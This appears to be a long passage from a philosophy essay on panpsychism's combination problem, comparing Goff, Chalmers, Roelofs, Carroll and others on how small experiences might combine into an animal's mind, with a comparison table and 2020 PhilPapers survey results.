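### Binding subjects together

Goff argues that conscious subjects may combine the way engine parts do, forming something further only when put together properly. The mere existence of several subjects doesn't produce another subject, but they might produce one if they stood in the right relation, which he calls phenomenal bonding.

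Goff doesn't think anyone can observe phenomenal bonding, the relation that would combine subjects. A person can introspect only one subject, and nobody can see subjects by looking at a brain. But physicists describe relations such as distance only in mathematical terms, so one of these relations might, in itself, be phenomenal bonding. Goff admits that we still wouldn't understand how subjects combine. He accepts this because he thinks panpsychism gives the simplest overall picture of the world.

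*Against Phenomenal Bonding* (2021) argues that the proposal fails. Miller, who also defends bonding, replied in 2022 that its argument rests on a misunderstanding of the problem. The proposal shows that James's hundred feelings might be missing a relation, but so far we know only that this relation is supposed to produce a new subject. Materialists could equally suppose that some unknown relation between neurons produces feeling, and Strawson would not accept that as an explanation.

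Chalmers also questions where bonding would stop, if bonded experiences belong to a single subject. Particles everywhere are related to one another in space and by cause. If bonding is one of these relations, and A is bonded to C whenever A is bonded to B and B to C, there would be one gigantic subject. If bonding doesn't pass along the chain in this way, there would be vast numbers of tiny subjects and no obvious reason for one the size of a trout. No basic physical relation seems to connect all the particles in an animal without also connecting them to particles outside it.

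Goff is willing to consider that every group of particles forms a subject, and that bonding is the real nature of spatial relations. Your nose, Goff's teeth and the planet Venus would then together form one subject. This avoids an arbitrary boundary between groups that form subjects and groups that don't, but it gives a trout no special status.

Luke Roelofs gives up the assumption that each experience belongs to only one subject. On this view, a whole can inherit the experiences of its parts, so the same pain might belong to both a neuron and the trout. If subjects can overlap, a feeling can belong to a second subject without leaving the first, whereas James described each feeling as shut in its own skin.

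Chalmers considers two versions of the view that wholes inherit their parts' experiences, one covering every whole and the other only wholes whose parts are suitably related. His objection to both is that we can still imagine the parts having experiences that the whole does not inherit. The principle of inheritance would then be a necessary truth that nobody could work out by reasoning. Panpsychists who refuse to let materialists rely on such truths would find that hard to accept.

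### Fusion and integrated information

A panpsychist could avoid having to explain how particles' experiences combine by saying that a trout's experience belongs to a single particle in its brain. But particles of the same kind are alike, so countless others throughout the universe would presumably have the trout's experience too.

Fusion is a more serious proposal. Seager suggests that small subjects can merge into a larger one, as two drops of water become one, so that their separate feelings no longer exist alongside the new one. However, Chalmers points out that an experience can't consist of experiences that no longer exist. The earlier ones can only have caused it, and some law must govern how they did.

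Quantum entanglement is one possible model of fusion. Physicists can't fully describe entangled particles separately, so they treat them as a single system. But Chalmers sees no sign of the stable entanglement across a brain that fusion would need. Even with such entanglement, the structure of a brain's quantum state would be very different from the structure of experience.

Mørch defends another version, in which the parts continue to exist but depend on the whole, and argues that an animal's experience could emerge from smaller ones for an intelligible reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Panpsychism* notes that the problem of adding up subjects is much less obvious if animal subjects are themselves basic. But such subjects still have to emerge, and if they affect what their particles do, matter in brains should sometimes behave in ways that physics doesn't predict.

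The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a rule for which systems are conscious. It uses a quantity called phi, which measures roughly how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. A system is conscious only if it has more phi than anything inside it and more than any larger thing it belongs to. A cup of coffee is not conscious if its molecules have more phi than the whole cup. A person's cerebral cortex is conscious if it has more phi than any of its neurons and more than the whole body.

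Cermeño Aínsa (2025), in *Evaluating Panpsychism*, argues that a panpsychist theory is more likely to succeed if it is compatible with integrated information theory and at least suggests how to solve the combination problem. Integrated information theory would help determine where one subject ends and another begins, and it doesn't need an arbitrary minimum size.

But the rule makes an animal's experience depend on its surroundings. If the bees in a hive began to influence one another so closely that the hive had more phi than any single bee, every bee would stop feeling anything, even if nothing had changed inside its head. The rule also doesn't explain why phi should matter. Chalmers observes that if the rule is a basic law of nature, then animal experience emerges from certain physical arrangements because of that law. A dualist could accept the same law without attributing experience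 to particles.

### Starting from the universe

Cosmopsychists reverse the problem by starting with one subject, the universe. This fits the idea that physical reality consists of fields that spread through all of space, with particles as ripples in them. In *The irony of Philip Goff's arguments*, Kastrup (2020) thinks that combining little subjects makes no physical sense because there are no separate particles.

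However, cosmopsychists then have to explain how a single universal subject gave rise to separate ones. We can imagine a conscious universe in which no trout has any experience of its own. Chalmers thinks this problem is just as hard as the original one.

Goff (2024), in *How Exactly Does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, accepts that new subjects appear through basic laws, but argues that their experiences don't have to be new. He imagines a witch who transfers her headaches to passers-by, who then have the very same headaches rather than similar ones. Likewise, a trout could take over experiences that had belonged to the universe. Closer To Truth's *Goff's Panpsychism* traces this distinction between new subjects and inherited experiences to his 2021 replies to critics.

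Two kinds of law would be necessary. One would specify where a new subject appears. The other would remove most of the detail in the universe's experience there, leaving only what matches the information in the animal's brain. Suppose someone experiences a lake surrounded by trees, with birds overhead. If another person took over only the experience of the trees and birds, the first would be left with the experience of the lake.

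Goff thinks this also solves the problem of structure. Having six sensations whose brain states form a circle doesn't give anyone the experience of a circle, so arranging the specks of experience in particles is not enough. But the universe's experience would already include the relations between things, and the trout could inherit some of these. The new subjects would not disturb physics, because the same fields would work as before.

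Goff's proposal is ingenious, but it relies on laws for most of its explanation. In 2020, Kastrup complained that Goff kept proposing speculative laws to account for "the magic of subject combination". The new theory replaces combination with the inheritance of experience, but it still needs a basic law under which a subject appears when a brain reaches a certain condition. Broad and Chalmers proposed similar laws without assuming a conscious universe. Goff can answer that his theory is simpler because all of its basic properties are experiences, but that doesn't explain why the law holds.

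### Doing without subjects

The writer Annaka Harris suggests that there are no subjects to combine. In *A Solution to the Combination Problem and the Future of Panpsychism* (2021), she argues that the idea of a subject comes from the illusion of having a self, and that consciousness may pervade the universe as a field.

*Consciousness is fundamental* (Harris, 2025) makes a broader case against the view that complex brains produce awareness. Harris notes that people often start running from danger before they are conscious of it, and concludes that the feeling of fear doesn't trigger the escape, although people think it does. She also warns against relying on people's reports of what they feel. Some epilepsy patients have had the main connection between the two halves of their brain cut as a treatment. Such a patient may talk as if nothing that reaches the right half is felt, although Harris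 thinks it is.

These patients also show why dropping the word "subject" doesn't remove the problem. Experiences come in groups. Someone's toothache occurs together with their view of the dentist's ceiling, but not with the dentist's view of their teeth. If Harris is right about the patients, cutting some nerve fibres can divide one group into two. Chalmers argues that a panpsychist who gives up subjects must still explain how many separate streams of experience could form one. A field that extends everywhere doesn't explain why a trout's pain isn't part of the same stream as the angler's excitement.

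Sam Coleman avoids small subjects in a different way. *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* argues that the world ultimately consists of qualities like those people experience, such as redness, but that these qualities can exist without anyone experiencing them. On this view, a brain makes some of them conscious by using them in the right way. No small subjects have to combine, but awareness has to come from things that lack it. Chalmers sees no reason why a brain function should explain awareness of a quality any better than it explains experience in general.

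In *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, Mendelovici replies that other theories face similar problems, since everyone has to explain how a sight and a sound become parts of one experience. She suggests that we don't know key facts about how mental things combine. She is right that materialists have to explain this unity, but they don't also have to explain how separate subjects in a brain become one subject.

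### A sponge, a jellyfish and a bee

A sponge's cells coordinate only loosely, according to Cognitive Wonderland, whereas a jellyfish has nerve nets and a bee has a brain with roughly a million neurons. These differences arose during evolution, though the three living animals are not stages in a single line of descent. Most panpsychists would say that the particles in all three have experience, but they still have to say whether each animal as a whole does.

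If every group of particles is a subject, then a bee, a sponge and a pebble are all subjects, and so is the sponge together with the pebble beside it. On this view, the first animal was not a new kind of subject. But a bee choosing a blue flower presumably experiences the colour and the scent together, and it would be very strange if the sponge and the pebble shared an experience like that. A panpsychist who says that experience follows information can explain the difference by pointing to the bee's brain. To find out when such organised experience began, they would have to ask, as Feinberg and Mallatt do, when animals became able to combine information from several senses.

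Most panpsychists would rather say that some groups of particles are subjects and others are not. Something must then have changed when the first animal-level subject appeared. The obvious differences between a bee and a sponge are in how their cells connect and what signals they exchange, since their electrons and the basic forces are the same. If bonding made the difference, it must depend on some such complicated arrangement. But as Chalmers points out, a relation this complicated is not basic. If bonding consists of many simpler relations, panpsychists have to explain how those combine, which is another combination problem.

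Under the fusion theory, many small subjects might have first merged in early jellyfish-like animals. Biologists who trace a signal through a nerve net find cells that release chemicals and change one another's voltage, but they find no event in which the cells, or the particles inside them, stop being separate things. Fusion would have to either accompany ordinary signalling without being detectable in it or change how the cells behave.

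Integrated information theory gives a more definite answer. If each cell in a sponge has more phi than the sponge, the cells may have experiences while the sponge has none. A nerve net could connect an animal's cells closely enough that the whole animal had more phi than any part. At that moment the animal would become conscious, and its cells would stop having experiences of their own. But without measuring phi, nobody can say whether *Hydra*, with its four nerve nets, contains one subject, four, or many conscious cells. Researchers cannot calculate phi exactly for even a small nervous system, because there are too many possible ways to divide it.

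Goff's laws would allow a subject to appear in any of the three animals. He leaves it to scientists to discover when one does, and mentions global workspace theory as an example of what they might find. The bee may qualify if a very simple workspace is enough, but no invertebrate does if a subject needs the kind of brain LeDoux has in mind. So Goff would have to settle the same disputes about learning, brain structure and unconscious perception that a materialist would.

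Researchers already study which animals are conscious without agreeing on whether matter itself is. Everything Evolves' *the evolution of consciousness* quotes the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which 276 researchers had signed within about a month. The declaration recognises "at least a realistic possibility" of experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates. A panpsychist can sign it for the same reasons as anyone else, but believing that particles are conscious provides no further evidence about which animals are.

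Some versions of panpsychism may have consequences that biologists could observe. Goff notes that if an animal's mind is something more than its parts and has powers of its own, we should not be able to fully predict the animal's behaviour from the behaviour of those parts. Researchers could then search for the first subjects by looking for animals whose neurons do things that chemistry and physics don't predict. Nobody has found any. If an animal's mind is nothing more than its parts, there may be no such difference to find. A bee's behaviour could give us reason to think that it feels something, but a sponge's simpler behaviour would not show that it feels nothing.

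Like materialists, these panpsychists have to choose between a sharp boundary and borderline cases. If they accept the Cambrian date that many biologists favour for the first awareness, they also have to explain why a new arrangement of nerve cells brought some of the specks together after they had all stayed separate for billions of years.

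## How the unexplained steps compare

Materialists and panpsychists both leave a step without a reason, and each side calls the other's step magic. Anyone who wants to know which step is worse has to ask the same questions about both:

1. How many principles does the account have to accept as brute?
2. Do those principles concern simple, basic things, or do they apply only to late and complex arrangements of matter?
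3. Do they explain anything besides awareness?
4. Could any evidence count against them?

Electric charge does well on all four tests. It is a single property of very simple things, it helps explain lightning, magnets and chemical bonds, and experiments could have contradicted it. People don't call it magic, even though physicists can't explain why electrons have it.

Smart's *Sensations and Brain Processes* discusses Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who believed that the Earth came into being about 4000 BC, complete with eroded cliffs and fossils. No discovery could refute Gosse, but he had to accept millions of separate facts without explanation, such as the shape of every pterodactyl bone. Smart thought that dualism had the same fault. No experiment could decide between his own view and epiphenomenalism, a form of dualism, so he chose the view with fewer unexplained facts.

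### Why panpsychism might take less on trust

Panpsychists often begin with the limits of physics. In *The nature of the physical world*, the British astronomer Arthur Eddington (1928) described how a physics problem reduces an elephant to a list of measurements. Its bulk becomes a set of caliper readings, and its colour becomes photometer readings. These measurements help predict what the elephant will do, but they don't describe what its matter is like in itself.

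The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the same was true of all physics. He wrote, in a passage that Strawson quotes, that physics is mathematical because we know so little about the physical world, and that "it is only its mathematical properties that we can discover". Russellian monism is named after him.

Eddington noticed one exception, his own brain. A scientist could take readings from it as from any other object, but Eddington also knew something about it from the inside, because he was conscious. In this case, experience lay behind the readings. He thought it "rather silly" to suppose that atoms have a nature incompatible with thought and then to wonder where thought comes from.

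Strawson (1999), in *Realistic Materialist Monism*, added that people find it hard to believe that a brain could be conscious partly because they picture it as a lump of soggy grey matter. Physicists instead describe the same region of space as an "astonishingly insubstantial play of energy", which seems less unlike experience. He admitted that this removes a source of puzzlement without explaining how energy and experience are related.

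By 2006, Strawson was also appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of not assuming more than one needs. He objected that there is "absolutely no evidence whatever" for matter that is entirely without experience, and that only this belief forces people to accept the miracle of brute emergence. Carruthers and Schechter, in *Can panpsychism bridge the explanatory gap?*, describe his claim as comparative. He thinks we can better understand how experience like ours arises from tiny experiences than how it could arise from none.

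Eddington and Russell show that physics leaves room for experience in electrons, but the appeal to Occam's razor is much weaker. If physicists can't discover the inner nature of matter, they have no evidence that it is experiential. Eddington's hint comes from human brains, the only matter we know from the inside. Brains are very unusual objects, so they give us a poor reason to expect experience in all other matter.

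Strawson couldn't defend panpsychism by saying that it is simpler to believe in one kind of matter than in two, because materialists also believe in one kind. They think that a brain and a rock consist of the same sort of matter, arranged differently. Strawson's original intuition is that a difference in arrangement couldn't be enough for awareness. Occam's razor can't support that intuition, because it favours panpsychism only if the intuition is right.

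### Why materialism might take less on trust

Panpsychists attribute experience to every particle, yet most of them expect this to make no difference to any experiment's result. Smart thought Strawson had simply added "experience" to the vocabulary of physics, and compared this to what Russell called the advantage of "theft over honest toil". Scientists have detailed theories of how neurons transmit signals and act as switches, but no similar theories of the felt qualities that Strawson believes in.

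In *Panpsychism again?* (2021), on Why Evolution Is True, Coyne similarly complained that panpsychism merely "fobs the problem of consciousness onto molecules". Tononi and Koch had some sympathy for the view. In *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* (2014), they admired its elegance but called it "singularly barren" because it offers no laws about how minds are organised or how they work.

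The American physicist Sean Carroll (2021) made this complaint more precise in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*. Physicists have combined the standard theory of particles with a theory of weak gravity, and Carroll calls the result the Core Theory. It doesn't cover dark matter or the Big Bang, but he argues that it covers everything that happens in a brain. Experiments have confirmed it for particles that exchange up to 100 billion electronvolts of energy. The chemical reactions in living things involve less than 100 electronvolts. If the theory fails in brains because of the energies involved, physicists have misjudged its range by a factor of more than a billion.

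A brain contains about 10²⁷ particles, but by the standards of particle physics it is "practically empty space". Carroll divides its volume into tiny cubes, each as wide as a standard length for the electron, and finds fewer than one particle for every 100,000 cubes. The number of particles is therefore no reason to think that a brain is too crowded or complicated for results from particle colliders to apply.

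Carroll then asks whether the mental side of a particle affects how the particle moves. If it does, the known equations are wrong, and panpsychists should provide the new ones. To predict how electrons scatter off one another, physicists have to count the states an electron can be in. If electrons could be happy or sad, the extra states would change the prediction, and experiments already rule out the changed prediction. If every electron were always happy, there would be no conflict with experiments, but the happiness would have no effect.

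The other possibility is that mental properties don't affect how anything moves. There could then be a world without these properties in which a zombie Goff wrote the same book defending panpsychism and a zombie Carroll wrote the same reply. Carroll says that on this view a person is in effect a zombie carrying a sealed box of "mental stuff", which the zombie can never look inside because whatever it learned would change what it said.

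### Goff's reply

Goff (2021), in *Putting Consciousness First*, answered that Carroll had misunderstood the view. Russellian panpsychists believe that an electron's charge *is* a very simple form of consciousness, not that the electron has a feeling in addition to its charge. On this view, consciousness does whatever charge does, so all of physics is about the effects of consciousness. Goff compares physicists to people who play chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. Carroll had also objected that experience changes while an electron's charge does not, but Goff sees nothing incoherent in a very simple mind whose experience never changes.

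This is a good answer to the charge that experience would do nothing, but it doesn't help with prediction. A player who learns that the bishop is ivory still doesn't know where it will move. A reader's comment on *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021), a post on Goff's blog Conscience and Consciousness, argues that if the idea that everything is consciousness gives no insight into why people behave as they do, it gives none into why they say they are conscious. What people say about their experience is therefore no evidence for panpsychism. Goff relies instead on each person's direct knowledge of their own experience. Most materialists accept that people have such knowledge, but nobody can learn anything about electrons from it.

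Carroll's argument is also limited. He shows that physicists can explain how the particles in a trout move, but the hard problem starts from the thought that such an explanation would leave open whether the hook hurts. He thinks that talk of experience describes physical events at a higher level, much as talk of water describes molecules, and that certain brain states "correspond" to certain experiences. Strawson would ask why they do. Carroll replies that what seems to be an explanatory gap may be a "satisfaction gap", in which people have an answer but don't like it. He may be right about identity claims, but he cannot establish this from the equations of particle physics.

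Goff also considers a riskier form of panpsychism, in which a conscious brain has powers of its own and the Core Theory alone would wrongly predict the later positions of some of its particles. Goff denies that this would contradict the theory, which could still be a complete account of what the particles contribute. In the same way, a magnet that lifts a nail does not refute the law of gravity. But Carroll claims that the Core Theory already includes every influence that matters in a brain, and that claim is false if this form of panpsychism is true.

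Goff thinks that neuroscientists know too little to rule out such powers, since one pixel of a brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons. Carroll concedes that existing experiments do not strictly exclude new laws for large collections of particles. But he thinks such laws would be a drastic change, because in quantum field theory a field at one point responds only to conditions there, not to the complexity of the surrounding brain. Not knowing how neurons produce behaviour gives us little reason to expect the physics inside them to fail.

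### From a cell to a Cambrian fish

The rival accounts are easier to compare if they all explain the same history, so the table uses three stages: the first cell, an early animal with a nerve net, and a small Cambrian fish whose brain maps its surroundings. The table is based on the assumption that an animal needs something like this fish's brain to have an experience of its own. A theorist who thinks a nerve net is enough can move the same steps one column to the left.

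| View | First cell | Nerve net | Cambrian fish | Where the unexplained step falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity materialism | No awareness | No awareness | Awareness, which is a process in the brain | At the fish: why this process is felt when others are not |
| Emergence by a basic law | No awareness | No awareness | Awareness, which accompanies a brain process by law | At the fish: why the law holds |
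| Illusionism | No felt experience | No felt experience | No felt experience | Probably after the fish: how brains came to misjudge their own states |
| Cellular theories | Awareness begins | Each cell is aware | The cells share one experience | At the first cell: how molecules make up something that feels. At the fish: how its cells share one experience |
| Panpsychism | Particles already have experience | Particles have experience, but the animal has none | Small experiences form a larger one | Before the first cell: why matter has experience. At the fish: how small experiences combine |

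Panpsychists still have an unexplained step in accounting for the fish's awareness, though it differs from the materialists' step. Goff thinks this is progress because the combination problem "looks more tractable" than the hard problem, but his latest solution still relies on a basic law.

Reber's "very small" miracle at the first cell doesn't remove the step at the fish either.

### How the tests change the verdict

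Illusionists need no brute principles, but this counts in their favour only for people who can doubt that burns hurt. Identity theorists also need none if Papineau is right that there is no reason why an identity holds. If he is wrong, they need a great many, because for pain, itches and the smell of coffee alike, they would have to explain why a particular process feels the way it does. Smart objected that dualists need a large number of laws, but a sceptic can reply that Smart needs an identity for each of those laws.

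Panpsychism does better on this test than its critics often allow. Physicists already accept charge as a brute fact, and Goff adds only a claim about what charge is. But if small experiences combine by a basic law, panpsychists need that law too, and they are then no better off than someone like Chalmers, whose view could require only one general law. Panpsychism has the advantage only if particles with experience, arranged as they are in a fish, necessarily make up the fish's experience, so that no such law is needed.

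The second test is whether the principles are basic or appear late. It counts heavily against a law that applies only to brains. Experience in particles does well, since it was there from the start, but a law of combination that first applied to animals would do as badly as the law Smart objected to.

Panpsychists can avoid this with a rule that covers everything. *Integrated information theory* (2026), a defence of Tononi's theory, describes most matter as "ontological dust", with only tiny forms of consciousness. The same rule applies to this dust and to brains, so nothing new has to take effect when animals evolve. This is an advantage over a law that covers only brains, though a dualist could adopt the rule too. Identity theorists can say that the test does not apply to them, because the identity between pain and a certain process did not begin in the Cambrian, even if the process first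 occurred then.

None of the views explains much else. Panpsychists can say what lies behind the measurements in Eddington's list, which is useful to anyone who thinks physics needs completing in this way, though most physicists do without it. Simpson (2024) extends the idea in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, suggesting that the universe as a whole has mental properties and intends certain ends, and that this explains why nature is orderly without changing any known law. But this explanation requires him to assume intentions as well as experience. Identity theorists can explain how pain moves a fin, but so can Russellian panpsychists.

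Evidence does little to decide between materialism and panpsychism. Goff (2023), in *Science vs Scientism in Consciousness Research*, imagines that scientists discover a perfect match between human consciousness and the highest level of integrated information. A materialist would say that consciousness *is* this information, a panpsychist that particles combine when it is present, and a dualist that a law connects the two. Goff concludes that materialism is no more testable than panpsychism. Roelofs (2021), in *Is Panpsychism at Odds with Science?*, agrees that panpsychism is not a scientific hypothesis, but denies that it conflicts with science. *A Higher Dimension of Consciousness* (2022) describes an attempt to construct a panpsychist model that experiments could refute, but calls the general view extremely difficult to falsify.

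If someone derived the painfulness of pain from facts about neurons, as chemists derived the properties of water, Strawson would lose his main reason for panpsychism. If neuroscientists found particles in brains that disobeyed the Core Theory, Carroll would be wrong, and Goff's riskier version of panpsychism would gain support, along with some kinds of dualism. Goff's version does best on this test because it makes a prediction that could fail, but that prediction also makes it the version that existing physics counts against most.

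Goff thinks people can tell by introspection that nothing could be a borderline case of consciousness. He prefers integrated information theory because it draws a sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, whereas a global workspace comes in degrees. But the difficulty of imagining a half-aware snail is only weak evidence that borderline cases are impossible.

So the ranking of identity materialism and panpsychism depends mostly on how many brute principles each is counted as having. Someone who accepts that identities need no reason will think materialists have nothing left to explain and panpsychists have invented the combination problem. Someone who thinks these identities do need a reason will find both accounts incomplete, and may prefer panpsychism because it treats experience as fundamental. Weighting the other tests more heavily changes less. A law confined to brains looks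 bad on the second and third tests whatever their weight, and a general law looks better the more it resembles panpsychism.

### What philosophers believe

For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, the latest large survey on these questions, Bourget and Chalmers questioned 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 51.9 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32.1 per cent towards non-physicalism, though these opinions are not evidence about whether fish or electrons are aware.

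A smaller group was asked a more specific question about consciousness and could choose more than one answer. Functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, received 33.0 per cent, dualism 22.0, identity theory 13.3, panpsychism 7.6 and eliminativism, which is close to illusionism, 4.5. In *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2021), Goff was pleased that panpsychism was included, because the 2009 survey had not listed it.

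About 65 per cent of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards consciousness in fish, 35 per cent in flies, 24 per cent in worms and 2.0 per cent in particles, while 7.6 per cent favoured panpsychism. Some people answered only one of the two questions, and some panpsychists start from the universe rather than from particles, but the difference suggests that panpsychism has more support than its best-known version, which holds that particles are conscious.

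In the same survey, 62.4 per cent of those who answered said there is a hard problem of consciousness. If the groups who answered were typical of the whole, at least one philosopher in seven is a physicalist who thinks the hard problem is real.
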